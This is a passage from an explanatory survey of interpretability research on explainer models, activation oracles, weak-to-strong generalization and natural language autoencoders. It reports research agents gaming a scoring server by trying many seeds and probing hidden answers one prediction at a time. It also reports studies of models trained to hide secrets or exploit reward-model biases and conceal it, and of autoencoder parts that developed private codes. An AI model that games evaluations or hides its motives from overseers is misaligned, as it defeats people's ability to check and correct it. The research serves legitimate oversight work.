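The explainer can only take in lists of the right length. Llama-3.1-8B uses lists of 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.1-70B uses lists of 8,192, so the larger model can't take in the smaller one's directions until they are converted. A projection, which is a table of weights, does the conversion. For example, if the target's lists had two numbers and the explainer's had three, a projection with rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) would turn (3, 5) into (3, 10, 8). Between the two Llama models, each layer of the target needs 8,192 rows of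 4,096 weights, or about 34 million weights, which have to be learned in training.

Two networks with activation lists of the same length can still need a translation between them. Qwen3-8B and the target, Llama-3.1-8B, both use 4,096 numbers, but the thousandth number in Qwen's list has nothing to do with the thousandth in Llama's. On the same text, their activations had a similarity of only 0.1%, compared with 96.6% between Llama-3.1-8B and its earlier version, Llama-3-8B.

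### Five explainers for one target

The researchers trained five models, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, and tested them on 1,550 new features. A judge model rated how close each description came to Neuronpedia's, and a simulator produced the usual explanation score. They also inserted full activations, which mix many features at once, although they had trained the explainers only on single features. All scores are out of 100.

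| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| The target without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

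Llama-3.1-70B is much more capable than the target, but as an explainer it at best tied with a copy of the target. On full activations it did worse than even a copy with no further training, although that copy's score is the best of five attempts per activation.

The two rows for the 70B model differ only in how the projection was initialized. One projection started out random, while the researchers had first trained the other to turn the target's activations on ordinary text into the 70B model's own activations on the same text. That training raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8 without making the explainer more capable.

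The 70B model's result is compatible with the parity view, which doesn't imply that every sufficiently capable explainer will succeed. But these explainers clearly weren't limited by capability, since a large increase in it didn't help, while a better translation helped a great deal.

The comparison put the 70B model at a disadvantage, however. The researchers trained both the model and its projection through low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that can change a model in only a limited number of ways. A random projection must therefore have stayed mostly random. Even with the pre-trained projection, the 70B model's activations had a similarity of only 21% to the target's. A better translation between the two models' activations might close or reverse the gap in results.

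Capability also mattered among models closely related to the target. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a copy of the target scored 43.5 with the judge, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely more than a method that copied the description of the most similar training feature (32.4). The researchers suggest that the skills gained from instruction tuning outweighed the slight mismatch in activations.

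Similarity also reduced the number of labels an explainer needed. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the training data, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final score, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower than the copy's. Needing fewer labels is a considerable practical advantage because describing a new network's features takes a lot of resources.

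The trained explainers even beat the labels they had learned from. The copy of the target scored 45.1 with the simulator, while Neuronpedia's descriptions scored 43.3. One feature responds to phrases like "rather than". Its label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", but the trained explainer described it as phrases that express comparisons or contrasts. The researchers also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed over 40 of those scores to poor labels and about 25 to mistakes by the explainer. The explainers probably beat their labels because many labelling mistakes follow no pattern, so an explainer can't learn to repeat them. It would presumably learn any consistent mistake in the labels.

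### Predicting what an intervention will do

The same researchers trained explainers to predict the results of two kinds of experiment. In activation patching, they replaced some of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In the other experiment, they gave the target a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "The answer is B", then removed the hint and recorded its answer. The table shows the percentage of results the explainer predicted exactly.

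| Target | Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model's explanations of itself were better than the other model's explanations of it. If one model were simply the better explainer, it would have explained both models better. The result is therefore evidence of privileged access, an advantage that a model has over other models in explaining itself.

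Matching activations can't fully explain why a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. When the researchers left the replaced activation out of the explainer's input, Qwen3-8B still predicted its own patching results better (59.9) than Llama-3.1-8B did with the activation (54.1). The hint experiment involved no inserted activations. A copy of the target probably benefits from giving nearly the same answers as the target, since it can predict the target's answer by working out its own.

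*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in reading its own activations is no sign of introspection either. A model already works with its own kind of activations, while any other model needs an extra step to align them. The source of the advantage matters little to a developer who only wants accurate descriptions, but it determines whether other models could acquire the same advantage. They could do so with a good enough projection if the advantage comes from alignment, but not if it comes from sharing the target's answers.

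Results on predicting behaviour are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting what the model would do next than an explanation of the same answer written by another model, even a stronger one. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predict another model's.

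The most direct challenge comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used the same pair of model families. The researchers' software finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, using 23,944 examples in each case. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

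They are unsure why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile, or a model may need more training on such varied behaviour before the advantage appears. All four trained explainers performed almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that saw the same conversations. On this task, then, training made up for both lower capability and a lack of similarity to the network.

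### Explainers that describe their own knowledge

An explainer might answer correctly without learning anything about the target. Suppose the target is processing a sentence about the United States, and researchers ask an explainer which currency the activations represent. The explainer could work out that the text is about the United States and answer "dollar" from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about six categories of facts. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to read its own activations, answered 64% of the questions correctly. The ordinary model also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text. Ministral-8B did worse with activations (61%) than with text alone (68%).

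An explainer that was given knowledge its target lacked made up answers from that knowledge. Extra ability can therefore make an explainer less accurate. For example, a very capable explainer might look at a weak model's activations on a list of reactions, recognise the pattern in the reactions, and wrongly report that the weak model had recognised it too.

In the same study, Ministral got at most 20% right in any category when reading Llama's activations, while Llama got between 41% and 84% when reading its own. Later work suggests that Ministral's poor results depended on how the researchers trained the translation.

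### Small explainers for larger networks

Two projects have used an explainer smaller than its target. In *Meta-Models* (2024), Costarelli, Allen and colleagues trained phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training questions were about sentiment, emotion and language. The researchers then tested whether phi-2 could tell when Llama was lying, which it had not been trained to do.

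After training on sentiment alone, phi-2 was right about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After training on sentiment, emotion and language together, it did little better than guessing. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the differences between training mixtures may be noise. The researchers also made Llama lie by showing it examples in the prompt, and phi-2 may have detected traces of those examples. Still, phi-2 recognised deception in a model about three times its size, and whether a model is lying is the kind of question for which a developer would most want a weaker, trusted explainer.

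*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) is a larger test. Its explainers receive each activation through an adapter, a small network that turns it into a series of artificial tokens. The researchers trained the adapter to help the explainer reconstruct the text the target was reading, then trained the adapter and explainer together to answer questions about the text. They compared explainers of four sizes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the correct one, and BERTScore measures how similar their meanings are.

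| Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 0.286 | 0.379 |

Qwen3-4B has half the target's parameters and scored nearly as well as a copy of the target. Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher than the copy, but the margin was small enough to be chance. With a well-trained adapter, similarity gave only a small advantage, and scores mostly rose with the explainer's size. This somewhat supports the idea that a poor translation was holding back the 70B model.

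The researchers also used Qwen3-4B to read four different targets, and it scored highest on the largest, Yi-1.5-34B. Parameter counts exaggerate the capability gap here, because Qwen3-4B is a year newer than Yi-1.5-34B. The texts were also simple, at most 64 tokens from sources such as news, tweets and encyclopedia entries, and a model with 4 billion parameters understands what they are about. The result shows that a smaller model can read a larger one's activations, but not that a model can describe a concept it lacks.

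The answers were also rough. Two judge models checked 50 answers that Qwen3-4B gave to factual questions by reading its own activations. They rated 64–70% of the answers at least partly right about the topic and 24–30% at least partly right about the details.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is an explainer trained to answer any question about a network's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by adding a low-rank adapter to a copy of the target network and training it on about a million examples. The examples included questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations.

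The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After its second layer, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. This scales the target's activation to the size the oracle is used to. The researchers chose to add the activation because replacing h with it made the numbers grow out of control during training.

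The oracles were tested on models trained to hide something. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never uses the word. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its training had included no activations from a model with a secret.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated this test with four oracles, each sharing all its weights with its target except for the two models' adapters. The oracles were as capable as their targets and almost identical to them, so missing concepts, mismatched activations and a capability gap, which cause difficulty for other explainers, should hardly have affected them. They still found the word, a single common one, in only 17% to 65% of samples.

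Part of the problem was how the researchers asked. When they gave the oracles a list of 20 candidate words and scored each word, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for one. The layer also mattered. The oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

The oracles' confidence ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100, were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's ratings were higher on average when it was wrong. How often an oracle repeated an answer over 20 attempts was a much better guide. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed. That raised accuracy on the secret-word test from 47% to 94%, but left an answer for only a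 fifth of the cases. They also improved the training data, which made the oracles less vague, but the oracles still often made things up.

Success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading activations, namely oracles, sparse autoencoder features, and natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations without labelled answers. None of them helped it predict how an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A planted secret is easier to find because the concept appears nowhere in the prompt.

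### A copy of the network as its explainer

A copy of the target is as capable as the target. If the parity view is right, a developer can meet its requirement for any network by copying the file, and then only needs to train the copy to describe activations. For the oracles, this training took 10 GPU-hours with Qwen3-8B and 90 with Llama-3.3-70B, which is very little compared with training the original models. A copy of the same size could therefore be enough, which would answer a LessWrong commenter's worry that every model would need a larger one to interpret it.

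Fine-tuning changes the copy slightly, so the copy explains the model as it was before training. This difference seems manageable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's output, and the trained copy then behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary text. The penalty did not improve the copy's predictions about itself.

Trusting a copy's explanations is a harder problem. People want an explanation of a powerful network partly because they don't know whether it is honest, and a copy starts out with the original's tendencies. If the target conceals something from its users, the copy may conceal it too when describing the target's activations. It may also have the same gaps. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept is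 weak evidence that the target isn't using it.

The secret-word tests don't settle whether a dishonest copy would give honest descriptions. The researchers used an adapter to train the target to keep its secret and made the oracle from the same model without that adapter, so the oracle had no secret and no training in keeping one. A more realistic test would be to make the oracle from the secret-keeping model and check whether the oracle's accuracy falls.

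Developers could use an earlier version of the target instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This would avoid any fault that appeared in later training, and the explanations may be nearly as accurate. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did, though the two models are nearly the same in ability. An older predecessor would be less similar and less capable, and might still share the target's faults. The published experiments don't test a much smaller model from the same family, such as Llama-3.1-8B explaining Llama-3.1-70B, which is the case that matters most here.

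A copy of the network would contain whatever concept the imagined chemistry feature stands for, so premise 1 of the argument for a matching explainer would not rule it out. But the copy would learn to describe features from labels written by other explainers, and if none of them had the concept, none of the labels would express it.

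## Training a strong explainer with weaker supervision

A copy of the target network trained on a weaker explainer's labels may learn to repeat that explainer's mistakes. It may instead learn from the labels what kind of answer people want, and then answer from its own greater knowledge. If copies reliably used their own knowledge in this way, developers could get correct descriptions that no weaker explainer could have written, and premise 3 of the argument for a matching explainer would be false.

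### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. OpenAI researchers began studying it in 2023 as a small-scale version of the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) took three steps for each task.

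1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling that the student could reach.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

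If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only matched its supervisor would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

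| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
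| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on chats without ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence method adds a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they conflict with the labels. It slightly hurt smaller students. In the chess method, a small model trains a somewhat larger one, which then trains an even larger one. A rising threshold would let developers explain networks in the same stepwise way. But the chess method helped little on the language questions and not at all on chatbot preferences.

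### Why a student may copy its teacher's errors

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative. It makes some random errors, and it also labels every review containing "not bad" as negative. Like the patternless mistakes in Neuronpedia's labels, the random errors are hard for a large student model to learn. The student can learn the "not bad" rule, which would make its answers match the labels more closely. But it has already learned a lot about sentiment from ordinary text, and using that knowledge may be easier than learning the rule. EleutherAI's explanation is that the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student gives the truth a higher prior probability.

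Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but their students agreed more often than that. The copying began to reduce the students' accuracy before they had finished one pass through the training data. Larger students had more capacity to imitate their supervisors, but agreed with them less than smaller students did.

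In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out which errors a student inherits from its teacher in a simplified setting, where the student's predictions depend linearly on its labels. In the basic case, the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The student also has an error floor, which is the error it would make even with correct labels.

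teacher's error = inherited + filtered

student's error = inherited + floor

The student has a lower error than its teacher if the filtered part of the teacher's error is larger than the floor. Suppose the floor is 1 and two teachers each have a total error of 10. If the first teacher's error is 2 inherited and 8 filtered, its student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If the second's is 8 inherited and 2 filtered, its student's error is 8 + 1 = 9. The first teacher is much more useful to this student, even though both teachers are equally accurate.

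Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone, however much there is, cannot always show whether weak labels will help. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Researchers need some correct answers, though often not many, to find out which world they are in.

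Other results give partial substitutes for correct answers. An inequality discussed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. Researchers can measure the misfit without correct answers, but the guarantee is only useful if ε is small, and that depends on assumptions they can't check the same way. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare what the two models' internal representations can capture. Their measure needs no labels, and it predicted trends in performance across 52 language models. A trend across many models is still weaker than a guarantee for one student.

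More labels from a weak teacher do not always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a linear student that has no advantage over its teacher in size or training method. In many cases the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels is in a middle range, because it learns too little of the task from too few labels and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. In a more favourable setting, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth.

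### Later results, and the correct answers behind them

EleutherAI repeated the OpenAI experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student, Llama 3 8B, recovered part of the gap on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative. EleutherAI then tried retraining on the student's own labels, changing the loss, and removing labels that conflicted with the strong model's activations, but none of these consistently beat plain training. The confidence term beat it on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a real gain. EleutherAI concluded that users of the method need a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check that a model has generalized as intended.

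Choosing which labels to keep can help more. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether each of its answers was correct, and kept only the highest-rated answers as labels for the student. On multiple-choice questions, the teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, was right 52.6% of the time, and the student, Qwen3-14B, was right 79.4% of the time before training. The student reached 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% with filtered ones and 87.0% with correct answers. The filter learned from correct answers to a related set of questions, and it became less reliable when the task changed format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

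The largest gain came from automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chatbot preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents' best method also worked on maths and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no detectable difference.

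The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against hidden correct answers. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Even when they searched honestly, the agents needed the server's scores to tell good methods from bad ones.

### Descriptions have no answer key

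The same experiment would be easy to run on explainers. Llama-3.2-1B could describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a copy of the larger model, the student, could train on those descriptions. A second copy could train on descriptions by GPT-5 to provide the ceiling. If the average explanation score on new features were 0.20 for the weak explainer, 0.32 for the student and 0.40 for the ceiling, the student would have recovered 60% of the gap between the weak explainer and the ceiling. No published study appears to have done this. The trained explainers that slightly outscored their Neuronpedia labels come closest, but a model more capable than those explainers probably wrote the labels.

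The proposed experiment is possible only because GPT-5 is far more capable than the target. Nobody could train the ceiling copy if the target were the most capable network available. Developers would then have only the student's explanation score, which depends on a scorer that can apply the description.

A student can also probably learn a weak explainer's errors, because the explainer will tend to describe unfamiliar features in the nearest familiar terms. If it labels every unfamiliar chemistry feature "organic chemistry", the student can learn to name only the broad subject, just as the film-review student could learn the "not bad" rule. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a related failure, in which the data contain patterns that correlate with the right answer only by coincidence. The paper's remedy is to retrain the student on the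 examples the student is most confident about, which helps only if the student is more often right when it is more confident.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic, and both apply to explanation. Future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, so a student might learn to write what its supervisor would have written. Their students had also probably been trained on ordinary text that included versions of the tasks. But the chemistry feature represents something no text describes, so a copy might use the concept to predict reactions without being able to express it readily.

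Developers could try training the student only on features that the weak explainer describes well, such as a feature for French cities, and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. A filter like the one in *Trust Functions* might select those descriptions. But the correct answers for training that filter would also come from features that people already understand.

### Natural language autoencoders

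Another approach replaces the teacher with a test that the explainer can practise against. A natural language autoencoder does this by turning an activation into text and the text back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic built these autoencoders for three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

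Each autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one being explained, reads those paragraphs and produces its own estimate ĥ of the activation. The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

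The researchers report the result as variance explained, which is 1 − L/V, where V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If V is 1 and L is 0.3, the text carries enough information to explain 70% of the variance.

Training had two stages. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the pair typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

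The second stage used no labels. The verbalizer wrote descriptions, the reconstructor predicted the activations from them, and the verbalizer received a higher reward when the error was smaller. The reconstructor trained at the same time. Variance explained rose to between 60% and 80%, and the descriptions became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

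For Opus 4.6, this is a kind of weak-to-strong training, since the older Opus 4.5 wrote the starting examples. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what another model would represent. Training on reconstruction could then reward descriptions that Opus 4.5 would not have written. But the two models are close in capability, and the experiment did not include a much weaker teacher for comparison.

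The starting examples also kept the text readable. In some early runs without them, the text turned into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising. The final method also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language.

### Rabbits, rewards and a hidden motive

If a description is accurate, changing it should change the target's behaviour in a matching way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation at the line break.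 The model's second line had originally ended with a starving rabbit, and after the change it ended with a ferocious mouse.

The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. It might also have only made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids that problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that its reward would be higher for even numbers, then asked for an odd one, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The model's original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

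The autoencoders also helped the researchers find causes they had not thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's text showed that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in their original language.

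Their most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behavior. Agents with the autoencoder could do this even without access to the audited model's training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

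The investigator, Sonnet 4.6, is much more capable than Haiku 3.5, so the audit does not test whether a weak investigator could use such a tool on a stronger network. It gives better evidence on whether a copy of a secretive network will reveal its secret, which the secret-word tests of activation oracles left open. The researchers built the autoencoder from the secretive model itself, and its text mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. But an autoencoder for a later layer never mentioned them as such, and the target had learned to hide its motive from users, not from a tool that reads its activations.

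Developers could also train an autoencoder on a version of the network that they trust more. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned copies of the original models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They recovered a model's secret word in most cases by describing in words how its activations differed from the original model's.

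### Why false details survive training

The texts often contain false details. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

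The loss may explain why. Suppose one part of an activation records which king a passage is about, and that there are many kings, which the network represents by unrelated directions of equal length. Without information about the king, the reconstructor's best estimate of that part has an error of 1. If the text names a king and is right with probability p, the reconstructor can reduce the average error to 1 − p² by learning to rely on the name only partly. With p at 0.25, the error is 0.94, so naming a king gets a slightly higher reward than naming none, even if the name is wrong three times out of four. A limit on the length of the text discourages such guesses only when something more useful could take their place.

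Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, and that a text can do this while wrongly describing what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested identification and accuracy separately on one released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to choose between descriptions. The reconstructor chose the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed from the original by one false claim, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï treated the autoencoder's original text as true, but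 some of its claims may have been false before the edit, which would also bring the result closer to chance.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in texts that a released autoencoder generated about activations in Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction of the activation clearly worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Reconstruction stayed accurate when the texts were paraphrased but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relied on the general subject of the text.

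Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might always write "silver" for a gold object, and the reconstructor would learn to read "silver" as gold, so a false description would get a high score. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes because it could use the true claims but not the coded ones. The larger autoencoders show little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French and shuffled their paragraphs with little loss. In Denamganaï's test, paraphrasing a description lowered the score by only 2.1% as much as replacing it with another activation's description.

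Another small experiment had the same gap between reconstruction and the accuracy of the descriptions. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained an autoencoder on the change in activation between the first and last layers of a half-billion-parameter model. Variance explained rose from 12% to 50% during training, but only 20 of 100 descriptions both made a plausible prediction about the next token and correctly identified which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. A larger model might do better.

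### Teaching with a better test

Training on reconstruction can teach an explainer to convey the general subject of an activation. A developer can use these explanations to find leads, then confirm them by other means. This training works poorly for teaching exact claims, which the chemistry feature would need. The explanation "organic chemistry" would already help the reconstructor, and stating the finer rule might improve the score too little to justify the extra words.

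Each of the proposed fixes requires some knowledge of the right answer. Dingeto trains the target network itself to keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. This reduced false descriptions, but someone has to choose the content first. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns an activation back into the text that produced it and has a separate, frozen model answer questions about that text. This recovered the gist up to 17.1 points more often than the strongest earlier method. But it recovers the target's input text, while the chemistry feature represents something the target computed.

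Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that beat closely matched false ones. For the Korean records, anyone who checks the passage can write a false rival. For the chemistry feature, a weak explainer could propose two rules without knowing which one was false. Researchers might be able to tell by editing the rule in the autoencoder's text, as they did with the rabbit, and checking whether the target's predictions for new reactions change as the edited rule implies. This would require no label, but it would require a reconstructor that understood the rule, and someone would still have to propose the rule.
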